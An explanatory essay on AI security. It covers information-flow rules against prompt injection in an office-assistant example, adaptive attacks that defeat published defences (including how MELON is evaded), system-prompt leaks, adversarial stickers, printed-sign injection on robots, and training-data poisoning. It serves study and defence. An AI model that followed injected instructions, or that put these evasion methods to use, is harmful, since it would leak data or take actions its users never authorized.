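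The rule on writing stops the Trojan horse in Dick's editor if Harry has a lower clearance than Dick. When Dick runs the editor at the secret level, the editor can't put secret text in a file that Harry can read. If Harry has the same clearance as Dick, the rules don't stop it. The rule on reading applies to both people and programs, but the rule on writing applies only to programs, because in Bell and LaPadula's model cleared people are trusted not to write secrets in an unclassified memo, while their software is not trusted.

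Biba reversed these rules to protect integrity, so that unreliable information does not reach things people rely on. In Biba's *strict integrity* policy, a program may read only objects at or above its own integrity level and may write only to objects at or below it.

Biba's *low-water-mark* rule is more permissive about reading. A program may read anything, but its level after reading is the lower of its own level and that of what it read:

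new level = min(program's level, object's level)

The restriction on writing still applies. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent needs both parts. Lowering the agent's level records that untrusted text may have influenced it, and the restriction on writing then prevents it from taking an action that requires trust.

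### Secrecy and integrity levels for the office assistant

The office example needs only two secrecy levels and two integrity levels. Secrecy level 1 means public, and level 2 means confidential. Integrity level 1 means that anyone may have written or influenced something, and level 2 means that the company vouches for it.

| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 1 | 1 |
| Outsider's email | 1 | 1 |
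| Assistant, at the start | 2 | 2 |
| Contract file | 2 | 2 |
| Mail to outsiders in the employee's name | 1 | 2 |

Outgoing mail has a low secrecy level because outsiders will read it, and a high integrity level because they will assume the company sent it. The next table applies the access matrix, the Bell–LaPadula rules and Biba's low-water-mark rule to each step of the attack.

| Step | Access matrix | Secrecy rules | Integrity rules |
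|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email enters the inbox | Allow | Allow: 1 is no higher than 1 | Allow: 1 is no lower than 1 |
| Assistant reads the email | Allow | Allow: 2 is above 1 | Allow, but the assistant drops to min(2, 1) = 1 |
| Assistant reads the contract | Allow | Allow: 2 is no lower than 2 | Allow, and the assistant stays at min(1, 2) = 1 |
| Assistant mails the contract out | Allow | **Block**: 2 is above 1 | **Block**: 1 is below 2 |

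Either set of rules alone prevents the theft at the last step. Other settings would prevent it earlier. If the assistant ran at secrecy level 1, it couldn't open the contract. Under strict integrity, it couldn't read the email, because the email's integrity level is below the assistant's.

The two sets of rules do not always block the same actions. Suppose the assistant could also edit the contract, and the outsider's email contained an instruction to change the payment terms. The secrecy rules would permit the edit, since a level-2 program may write to a level-2 file, but the integrity rules would block it because the assistant's integrity level has dropped to 1.

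Now suppose no outsider has written, and the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the client's lawyer. The integrity rules permit this, but the secrecy rules don't. The request is reasonable, so a company that uses secrecy rules also needs a way for an authorized person to approve a release.

### The cost of reading one email

The low-water-mark rule stops the attack by taking away most of what makes the assistant useful. After the assistant reads one outside email, it can't send mail in the employee's name or change any file the company relies on. It can still write a summary, but only to a location with integrity level 1.

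Reading something more trustworthy doesn't restore the assistant's level, because the minimum of 1 and 2 is still 1. A new instruction from the employee doesn't restore it either. If the first of forty messages comes from outside, the assistant loses its privileges before it opens the second, even if the outside message is a harmless newsletter.

The company can restart the assistant, which resets the level but also removes what it has read. The company could also handle each message in a separate run so that one stranger's email doesn't affect the next, but this doesn't help when the privileged action is a reply to the stranger. The other way to raise the level is *endorsement*, in which a trusted person or process approves a specific piece of information or action. A person's approval only helps if they can see what they are approving. In the Cursor demonstration described earlier, the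 confirmation box didn't show the private key that the agent was about to send.

Researchers have tried to reduce how much such rules limit an agent's usefulness. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses a label that falls as an agent reads data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports "a modest loss in utility" from a design that hides some untrusted data from the model.

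### Dropping to the sender's privileges

The NCSC post includes a simpler rule, from an exchange on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a language model is processing text from someone else, it should have only that person's privileges. In David C's email example, a company wouldn't give a stranger privileged tools, so it shouldn't let a model use them while processing that stranger's email.

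The rule resembles Biba's, but uses a person's permissions instead of a numbered level. In the access matrix, the assistant would keep only the permissions the outsider has. The outsider is not allowed to read the contract, so a full application of this rule would stop the attack when the assistant tries to open the file, one step earlier than the low-water mark does.

In this form, the rule doesn't cover a model that has read text from several people. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) gives a version that does, in which an action may go ahead only if every party that influenced it has permission to perform it. The paper describes this as a form of Biba's low-water mark that keeps track of who the parties are. In its example, a user asks an agent to create a calendar event, and the agent does. If the agent has also read an outside document, the document's author counts as an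 influence. That author has no permission to create the event, so the software refuses without having to work out whether the document was hostile.

Tracking whose messages the assistant has read allows distinctions that a single integrity level doesn't. Suppose a supplier may file invoices in a shared folder and a client may book meetings. Both might have integrity level 1, but neither may do what the other does, so after reading a message from each, the assistant can do neither. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that changing the order of work can avoid some of these refusals. For example, the assistant could read the client's message and book the meeting before opening the supplier's. Reordering doesn't help when an action depends on both messages.

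Their proof doesn't cover the office theft. It leaves out messages, which they treat as disclosures under separate rules, and they state that it does not guarantee that data can't be taken out. Permission to perform an action also doesn't restrict who receives a message or what is attached to it. If a policy lets anyone send email, the assistant could still send the contract after reading the outsider's message. To prevent this, the policy would have to treat sending this file in this employee's name as a separate privilege.

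Any such rule needs a reliable record of who wrote what, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a short proof that this record has to come from outside the model. If two people write identical documents and only one of them has permission for an action, a defence that uses only the text and the user's request, and always treats the same text the same way, has to treat both documents alike. It will either allow an action it should refuse or refuse one it should allow.

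The record can also be wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that someone could trick a user into pasting a stranger's text into a request, and the software would then label that text as the user's own words. The same happens if an employee copies a hostile email into a company document and the software lists only the employee as the text's author.

### Calling it "unauthorized use"

Someone might object that the attack was unauthorized, since the federal definition of information security covers unauthorized "use" and "disclosure" as well as access. The company provided the assistant for its employee's work, and nobody authorized the outsider to use it to get a contract.

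This is correct, and the phrase is useful because it makes clear that the company didn't agree to the outcome. Its security team can therefore treat the episode as an incident even if they find no break-in. The phrase is also more accurate than "unauthorized access", since the attack used only permitted access.

Calling such an attack "unauthorized use" doesn't identify which operation the software should have refused. Suppose that on Monday an employee asks an AI assistant to email a contract to a new client, and on Tuesday a stranger's email gets the assistant to send the contract to the stranger. On both days, the file system and mail server receive the same kinds of request from the same program with the same permissions. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) states that an agent under an attacker's influence can stay within the authority it was granted and still violate the intent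 of its task.

To tell Monday's case from Tuesday's, the software needs to know why the assistant acted. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on whose instruction led to it, what objective the agent was pursuing and whether the action served that objective. They define functions that would identify which inputs an agent followed, where those inputs came from and what objectives were behind its actions. But they present these functions as ideals that real software can only approximate, because it would have to infer the answers from the workings of a neural network.

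A permission check may also have to decide before there is evidence of an attack. Hempel and colleagues describe an agent that follows an outside guide to set up a software project. As the guide instructs, the agent installs a script that runs whenever someone commits a change to the project. Legitimate projects use such scripts too, so a rule against them would disrupt ordinary work. This one tries to send out a private key, but that becomes apparent only when it runs, which is too late for a check that must allow or refuse the installation immediately.

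## Prompt injection compared with older attacks carried in data

One objection to treating sanctioned-input attacks as a separate class is that attackers have sent harmful material through permitted channels for decades, and an email that misleads an AI assistant looks like one more example. Three well-known software flaws and the ordinary phishing email support this objection.

### Four older attacks

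*SQL injection* affects websites that keep their records in a database. SQL is a language for giving databases commands. When a visitor types a name into a search box, a badly written site pastes the name into a command. If the visitor includes characters with a special meaning in SQL, the database treats part of the "name" as a command and may reveal or change records the visitor has no right to see.

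*Cross-site scripting* affects sites that show visitors what other people have written, such as comments. If a site copies a comment into its page unchanged and the comment contains program code, the next visitor's browser runs the code as if the site's owner had written it. The code can act on the site as that visitor.

A *buffer overflow* is a flaw in how a program uses memory. The program sets aside a fixed space, called a buffer, for an input such as a file name. If it doesn't check the input's length, an input longer than the buffer overwrites the neighbouring memory, which may hold the location of the next instruction to run. An attacker can choose the excess so that the processor runs instructions that arrived as part of the file name.

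A *phishing* email persuades a person to do something harmful, such as typing a password into a fake login page or paying a false invoice. The mail server delivers it like any other message.

Search boxes, comment forms, file names and inboxes all exist to take in data, often from strangers. The objection is therefore right that hostile input is an old route of attack, and that route can't be what makes attacks on AI systems new. But the three software attacks usually get the attacker into something that was closed to them, such as the database, another visitor's account or the machine. Phishing often does too, through a stolen password. Security teams could therefore treat these attacks as intrusions and the hostile input as the way in. In the office example, by contrast, the outsider got the contract without getting into anything that was closed to them.

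### Separating instructions from data

The usual reply to the objection is about repair:

1. The older software flaws arose because programs confused data with instructions, and developers fixed them by keeping the two apart.
2. A language model takes in instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its design enforces a boundary between them.
3. Developers can therefore make prompt injection rarer and less harmful, but they may never be able to remove it.

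This is the reasoning behind David C's phrase "inherently confusable". The NCSC post says there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as developers can fix SQL injection.

The standard fix for SQL injection is a *parameterized query*. The site first sends the database a command with a gap in it, then sends the visitor's text separately. The command is already fixed when the text arrives, so the text can only fill the gap. For cross-site scripting, the site converts special characters into a form that browsers display but don't run. For buffer overflows, the operating system can mark the memory that holds input as non-executable, so the processor won't run anything stored there.

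These repairs took a long time to spread. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better habits made it rare on websites. The repairs are also less complete than the first premise suggests. Non-executable memory stops an attacker from running instructions they sent, but a skilled attacker can sometimes chain instructions already in the program. Cross-site scripting still occurs wherever a developer forgets to convert a piece of text.

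Unlike any current defence against prompt injection, a parameterized query works on every possible input, and a developer can confirm that it is in place by reading the code.

### One stream of tokens

Developers label the parts of a model's input, for example as system instructions, a user's message or a tool's output. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) explains that these labels are conventions. A model learns in training to give some labels priority over others, and this learned priority can fail on inputs unlike those in its training.

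Serpa and colleagues tested this on 363 models from a commercial catalog. They gave each model a random 16-character code and told it never to reveal the code. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to talk the model into revealing it. The agent got the code from 296 of the models. The researchers discarded 17 of the others and had not finished with the remaining 50, so no model can be counted as having resisted. More than half of the successful attacks involved switching to a language other than English, most often French. The attacks were direct prompt injection. Because a single leak counted as a success, the result shows how widespread the weakness is but not how often an attack succeeds.

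Ordinary language makes the boundary between data and instructions hard to draw even in principle. A database should never obey a command in a search box, but an office assistant is supposed to act on some of what it reads in the inbox. A client's request for a copy of their contract, for example, is both information and an instruction. Even if every outside message were perfectly labeled as such, the assistant would still have to work out which requests its user would want it to carry out.

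In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the missing boundary between instructions and data. They added four special tokens to mark where the trusted instructions and the outside data each start and end. Training adjusted only the model's representation of these tokens. On one standard test, the success rate of attacks on four small models fell from between 55% and 94% to zero. The position of the tokens mattered a lot. In one model trained with a simplified version of the method, which left out part of the training objective, 23% of attacks succeeded with all four tokens at the front of the input, compared with 0.5% with the tokens at the actual boundaries.

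So a model can learn something like a boundary. But the model's own network still interprets the markers, and up to 13% of attacks got through on another test. Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. These attackers forged the markers in only five fixed ways, all of which had appeared in training, whereas a determined attacker would try new ones.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

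Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test of such attackers so far in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using methods chosen to suit each one. In three of the four methods, a program tries some text, scores the system's response and uses the score to choose what to try next. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

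Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The table lists six that were meant to stop prompt injection and the success rate of an automated attack on each.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
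| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Uses a second model to screen the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to screen the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against fixed lists of known attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for the first two defences and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

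MELON runs the agent once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tools' output and not from the user. An attacker who knows this can evade MELON by writing an instruction that applies only when the agent isn't summarizing, so that the malicious call doesn't appear in the second run.

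Many of the successful attacks didn't look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a routine record-keeping step that company policy required. A filter strict enough to catch such text would also catch a lot of real office mail.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, for the screening models, access to the screen's confidence scores. They warn against comparing the rates with one another because the tests differed. In a subset of the scenarios, the human contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

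### Frontier models in 2026

These defences protected older models, and newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which chose 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a 9.2% attack success rate after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

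The benchmark keeps changing. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September figure for the same model is 4.8%, and by then the company had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to the results it reports. The new attacks are an obvious explanation for the rise, though some of it may come from other changes to the test.

Tests with an adaptive attacker give much more worrying results. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker called Shade, which learns from the responses of the models it attacks. In a test with 40 coding scenarios and 200 attempts at each, one version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same scenarios, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Opus 5 was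 the same in both tests, so an attack success rate depends on the attacker as much as on the model.

When a filter suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 involves hacking, the service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All of the successful attacks in this test were on Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. This is encouraging, but the filter had diverted about 64% of requests, probably including many of those that looked most like attacks. Customers get the same substitution, so the 56.87% figure fairly describes the service without extra safeguards, though not Fable 5.1 itself.

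The next table compares attack success per attempt with success over many attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from Anthropic's September card. The tests differ too much for the rows to show a trend.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Success over repeated attempts |
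|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 attempts, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Fable 5.1, fixed attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 |
| Fable 5.1, Shade, operating a computer's screen | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios within 200 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger Shade, coding | 56.87% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 |
| Same coding test, with added safeguards | 12.80% | 36 of 40 scenarios within 200 |

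If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Opus 4.5, with *p* at 4.7%, this gives 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Evidently, attacks succeeded quickly on some tasks and still failed after a hundred attempts on others. An attacker who can choose among targets will succeed more often than the average, and one who needs a particular file from a particular company may succeed less often.

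The safeguards in the last row are programs that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. They cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Whether those successes matter depends on how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices.

Anthropic calls the stronger coding test highly permissive because Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt may expose them. That is reasonable, but anyone can open an account and practise on the same model, even without the victim's files.

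The results look best in browsers. With the full set of safeguards, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser scenarios. However, the attacks were written against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and hadn't been adapted to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test.

Most of these figures are for Claude, partly because other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from four developers in spring 2026, and only the one for Claude Opus 4.8 included success rates for repeated attempts. Outside testers provide a little of the missing data. The security company PromptArmor says the attacks in its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, work on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4.

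All of this is strong evidence that developers can reduce prompt injection, but weak evidence that they can't eliminate it, because a successful attack shows a vulnerability in only the tested model. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, but that is a forecast. Nobody has yet shown that a model has the kind of protection a parameterized query gives, since even a score of zero against 110 scenarios covers only those scenarios.

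### Training on more attacks

Developers commonly harden a model by running an automated attacker against it, collecting the attacks that work, and training the model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that a larger collection of attacks doesn't always produce a safer model.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. In its worst result, the copy trained on PISmith's attacks was hijacked in 47.5% of tests, against 27.5% for the other copy.

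The comparison is between two trained agents, although some news coverage gave the impression that training on more attacks had made the agents worse than before. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers picked the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the untrained Qwen model. The agent trained on the larger collection of attacks was hijacked on 19 tasks, and the other on 11. The larger collection also did worse in two of the three other comparisons, but by only one or two tasks, and did better by one task in the third. So the general claim rests mostly on a single large gap.

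The proposed explanation is more persuasive than the numbers. An attack tool is rewarded whenever an attack works, so once it finds a successful trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. He et al. sorted the successful attacks by technique and found that both collections soon stopped adding new techniques. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick, but not necessarily others.

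They then built an attack tool that earns extra reward for a new technique, and used an improved training method to train agents built on small models on its attacks. Attackers who could adapt over about 250 attempts hijacked these agents in 0% to 10% of the same difficult tasks, which is a large improvement.

Training can also make an agent less useful. An agent that gives up whenever a document contains something like an order is safe from hijacking but doesn't finish its work. With one of the older training methods, the share of ordinary tasks that a Llama model completed fell from 40% to about 16%. Parameterized queries have no comparable drawback, since a site that uses them can still search for any name.

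### People are confusable too

Phishing is the hardest of the older attacks for the reply to address, because defending against it never depended on separating instructions from data. An employee gets real and fraudulent requests in the same inbox and the same language and has to judge which is which, with no equivalent of a parameterized query to prevent mistakes. Companies added spam filters and staff training, required a second login step so that a stolen password wasn't enough, and made a second person approve large payments, but they didn't rebuild their security around the problem. An objector can say that an AI agent is effectively another employee who is sometimes fooled by an email, and that companies already know how to manage that risk.

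Much of this is right. In both cases it is sensible to assume that some attacks will succeed and to focus on how much damage one can do. David C recommends using controls outside the model to limit the system's actions, logging what it does, and investigating failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. A company would take similar precautions with a gullible employee. Few companies could avoid that risk by doing without staff, but the post adds that an organization that can't tolerate the remaining risk from prompt injection may not have a good use for a language model.

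The analogy is weaker on scale. Employees differ in what they know and what makes them suspicious, so an email that fools one may not fool the next. Thousands of companies may run their assistants on the same model, so the assistants' failures will be much more alike than those of a thousand people. Anthropic notes that an attacker therefore doesn't need to pick a victim, but it goes too far in saying that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes "compromises every agent that summarizes it". The same attack can work on one attempt and fail on another, and companies configure their agents differently.

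A person who gets 200 versions of the same strange request will notice and probably tell someone, but an agent that starts each task afresh has no memory of the earlier versions. An attacker can also rehearse in private on their own copy of the same product until an attack works before sending it to a victim, which isn't possible when the target is a person, such as a company's accountant.

Prompt injection can also take effect faster than phishing. A person who receives an odd payment request may put it off or phone the supplier to check. The AI office assistant can read a message, find a file and send it out within seconds, with nobody watching. Companies often rely on the first employee who reports a phishing email to protect the others, and that doesn't work if the agents have all acted before anyone has read the message.

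Some of these differences also help the defender. A developer that learns of a new attack can test it against the model thousands of times and then update every customer's agent at once. Staff training has to reach employees one at a time, and people forget it. An agent also doesn't get tired or mind a rule that slows its work.

The controls that worked for phishing may be harder to apply to prompt injection. Having a second person approve large payments works because an accounts department makes a limited number of them. If an assistant handles hundreds of messages a day and asks for approval of every file it sends, the person reviewing those requests will soon approve them without looking.

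## Inputs that mislead without giving instructions

Prompt injection depends on instructions, but attackers can also do harm with content that contains none. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. An attacker could email the assistant an order to pay someone else, or send a convincing invoice with their own account number. If the assistant pays the false invoice, it has followed only the employee's instructions.

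The order is *commanding* content and the false invoice is *deceiving* content. An assistant that took orders only from its user would ignore the attacker's order, but the false invoice would be just as effective.

Deception of this kind is much older than AI. Comiter compares it to the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up across the Channel from Calais before D-Day. German analysts concluded from photographs of the tanks that the invasion would come at Calais, so Germany left Normandy under-fortified.

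### Evasion attacks

In the standard definition of an evasion attack, the input is a list of numbers *x*, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and *f* is the model. The attacker looks for a change *d* such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*, with ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε

Here *t* is the output the attacker wants, ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Researchers often measure size by the biggest change to any single number in the input. An attacker with a less specific goal may accept any wrong answer.

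*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses a common test on small color photographs. Color values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8, which people usually don't notice. A model's *robust accuracy* is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. One standard network classified about 95% of ordinary images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because testers can't try every allowed change and a better attack may exist.

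The limit ε makes the problem precise enough to measure, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. A large sticker on a sign exceeds the limit but may still look harmless to a driver.

### Why small changes can fool a model

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. All of these changes push the total in the same direction. If there are *n* inputs and the average size of a weight is *m*, the total moves by

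ε × *m* × *n*

With ε at 0.01 and *m* at 0.5, the total moves by 0.5 if there are 100 inputs and by 50 if there are 10,000. An image has many thousands of inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large effect. Random noise of the same size moves the total much less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits. They argued that neural networks behave almost like these simple models and are therefore vulnerable for the same reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found it false. A network's behaviour changed more irregularly between an ordinary image and its altered version than in a random direction. The arithmetic is right for simple models but is at best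 part of the explanation for neural networks.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the patterns that models learn. Some patterns in images predict the right answer well but are fragile and mean nothing to people. Training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a model from using these patterns, so an attacker can mislead it by changing them without altering anything a person would recognize. This doesn't explain every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes these attacks from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one particular set of model weights.

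Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They measured how many independent ways an image could vary while a network still confidently classified it as a cat, for example. For the standard network, the number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. By the same measure, real photographs of a single category vary in only about 10 ways. The network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that a picture of a dog is always close to it.

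If this is right, networks with smaller regions should be harder to fool, and Salvatore and colleagues found that pattern across the 18 networks they tested. This correlation doesn't prove that the size of the region causes the weakness. But even the most robust networks had regions far larger than those of real photographs, and the researchers judge networks "still nowhere near as robust as human vision".

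### Stickers on road signs

The best-known physical evasion attack comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. A change that works on one digital image may fail on a real sign, because the camera moves and the printer gets colors slightly wrong. Eykholt and colleagues therefore searched for a single pattern that worked on average over many photographs of a stop sign, taken from different distances and angles. The search penalized large changes and colors a printer couldn't reproduce, and it kept the pattern within chosen parts of the sign so it would pass for graffiti.

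They tested the results on two sign classifiers they had built, one trained on US signs and the other mostly on German ones. The still photographs covered 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away. For the video, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour with a phone camera on the car, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier chose the particular speed limit sign they had targeted.

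| Classifier | Change to the stop sign | Success in still photographs | Success in video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs | Printed poster covering the sign | 100% | 100% |
| US signs | Stickers resembling graffiti lettering | 67% | Not reported |
| US signs | Black and white stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Mostly German signs | Black and white stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Both classifiers reliably recognized the unaltered sign. Some attacks succeeded only by a small margin. From 5 feet away at a 45-degree angle, for example, the US classifier gave the stickered sign a 37% chance of being a speed limit sign and a 31% chance of being a stop sign.

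The attackers also had advantages that a vandal might lack, since they knew everything about the models and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame. When they cropped less carefully, the stickers' success rate fell to 70% on the US classifier and 60% on the other, though the models still gave some wrong answer at least 90% of the time.

Before a car can classify the sign, it has to find it in a whole street scene, using software called a detector. A reply published the same year was titled *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method had fooled a detector.

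The experiments show that stickers can defeat a sign classifier in realistic conditions. They don't support Comiter's much stronger claim that a few pieces of tape could turn a stop sign into a green light and cause an accident, because none of them involved an attack on a complete driving system, which may also have a map and other sensors.

### Printed words and robots

Some newer robots and vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and can read words in a scene. An attacker may then need only a printed sign to mislead the system. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this requires no access to where users type their requests.

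*CHAI* (2025) describes a program that searches for signs whose wording and visual design work across many scenes. The signs changed the decisions of systems that land drones in emergencies, drive cars and track objects, with success rates of up to 93%. Printed signs also worked against a small robotic vehicle.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala et al., 2026) tested 20 printed texts on a robot that sorts objects. Some of the texts redefined the task and others claimed to come from someone in authority. Of the three defences tested, warning the model in its instructions was 75% to 100% effective, depending on the model, a second verification step was 85% to 100% effective, and covering all text in the image before the model received it was 100% effective.

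Covering text works for a sorting robot that can do its job without reading, but a car that did the same would miss stop signs. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user asked a robot arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten note warning against touching the wet paint. The robot, running on the older model GPT-4o, ignored the note and moved the toy. In another demonstration, the robot refused a safe request when a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around".

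The wet-paint note states a fact and gives an order. The robot should act on it, whoever wrote it, because the fact matters to the user. A false note in the same handwriting would be just as persuasive, and a rule against taking orders from signs would block both notes. Signs are therefore harder to classify than the invoice. An instruction to land on a particular roof (commanding content) and the words "empty roof" above a crowd (deceiving content) could both send a drone to the same place.

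Whether someone has permission to place such an input is a separate question. A vandal has no right to alter a public stop sign, but people may usually put a poster in their own front window, even if passing cars detect it.

### Signals that imitate the world

*Sensor spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false signal. It is hard to classify because the system is meant to use the sensor, but the signal arrives in a way its designers never intended.

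A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them. An attacker on the ground can transmit imitations slightly stronger than the real signals, causing the receiver to calculate a false position. The attack works only by deception, since an autopilot using that position still steers towards the destination its user chose.

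The receiver's antenna is meant to pick up radio signals on this frequency, but by law only satellite operators may send them. The attacker has therefore broken a rule about access, not just one about content, but hasn't got into the receiver, an account or any stored data. This makes the attack neither a sanctioned-input attack nor an intrusion.

The laser attack on a voice assistant is hard to classify because the assistant's makers meant it to respond only to sound. Light of varying brightness can make some microphones produce the same electrical signal as speech, and the assistant then processes a command that nobody spoke. Because that signal carries an instruction, spoofing a sensor doesn't always mean deceiving a system about the world.

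In January 2017, a television presenter quoted a child's request to Amazon's Alexa for a dollhouse, and some viewers' devices reportedly tried to order one. The devices picked up the sound through their microphones, as designed, so an attacker who deliberately broadcast such a phrase would be using a permitted channel.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack in which the attacker puts a nearly invisible dotted sticker on the camera instead of on the object it films. The attacker has to touch the victim's equipment, so this is closer to tampering than to hostile input.

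### Training data from expired domains and timed edits

An attacker can also mislead a model before anyone uses it, by corrupting its training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues list evasion and poisoning as separate attacks, but either can consist of false data sent through a permitted channel.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could poison training data cheaply. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses a list has to download the images again. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different picture at the old address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

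They bought some of these domains and counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned, but returned only an error message. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. Although they left the captions unchanged, the attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. With a different set of 1,000 images, they got a chosen image labeled as obscene more than 90% of the time.

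A second attack targets the snapshots of Wikipedia that AI developers train on. Wikipedia made these snapshots twice a month on a published schedule, and the software copied articles in a fixed order, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article and edit the article just beforehand. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the false version would stay in the snapshot.

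Anyone may buy an expired domain or edit most Wikipedia articles, so neither attack requires a break-in. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the first attack and found none. They recommended publishing a hash of each image, so that users can detect a replacement, and randomizing or delaying the Wikipedia snapshots. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted hashes. But checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized, and in LAION-400M about 175 million images had changed in some way within months.

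### How much poison a model needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned samples even when a model is larger and trains on more text. Researchers had for years described poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger models were safer because an attacker would have to write more poison. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others.

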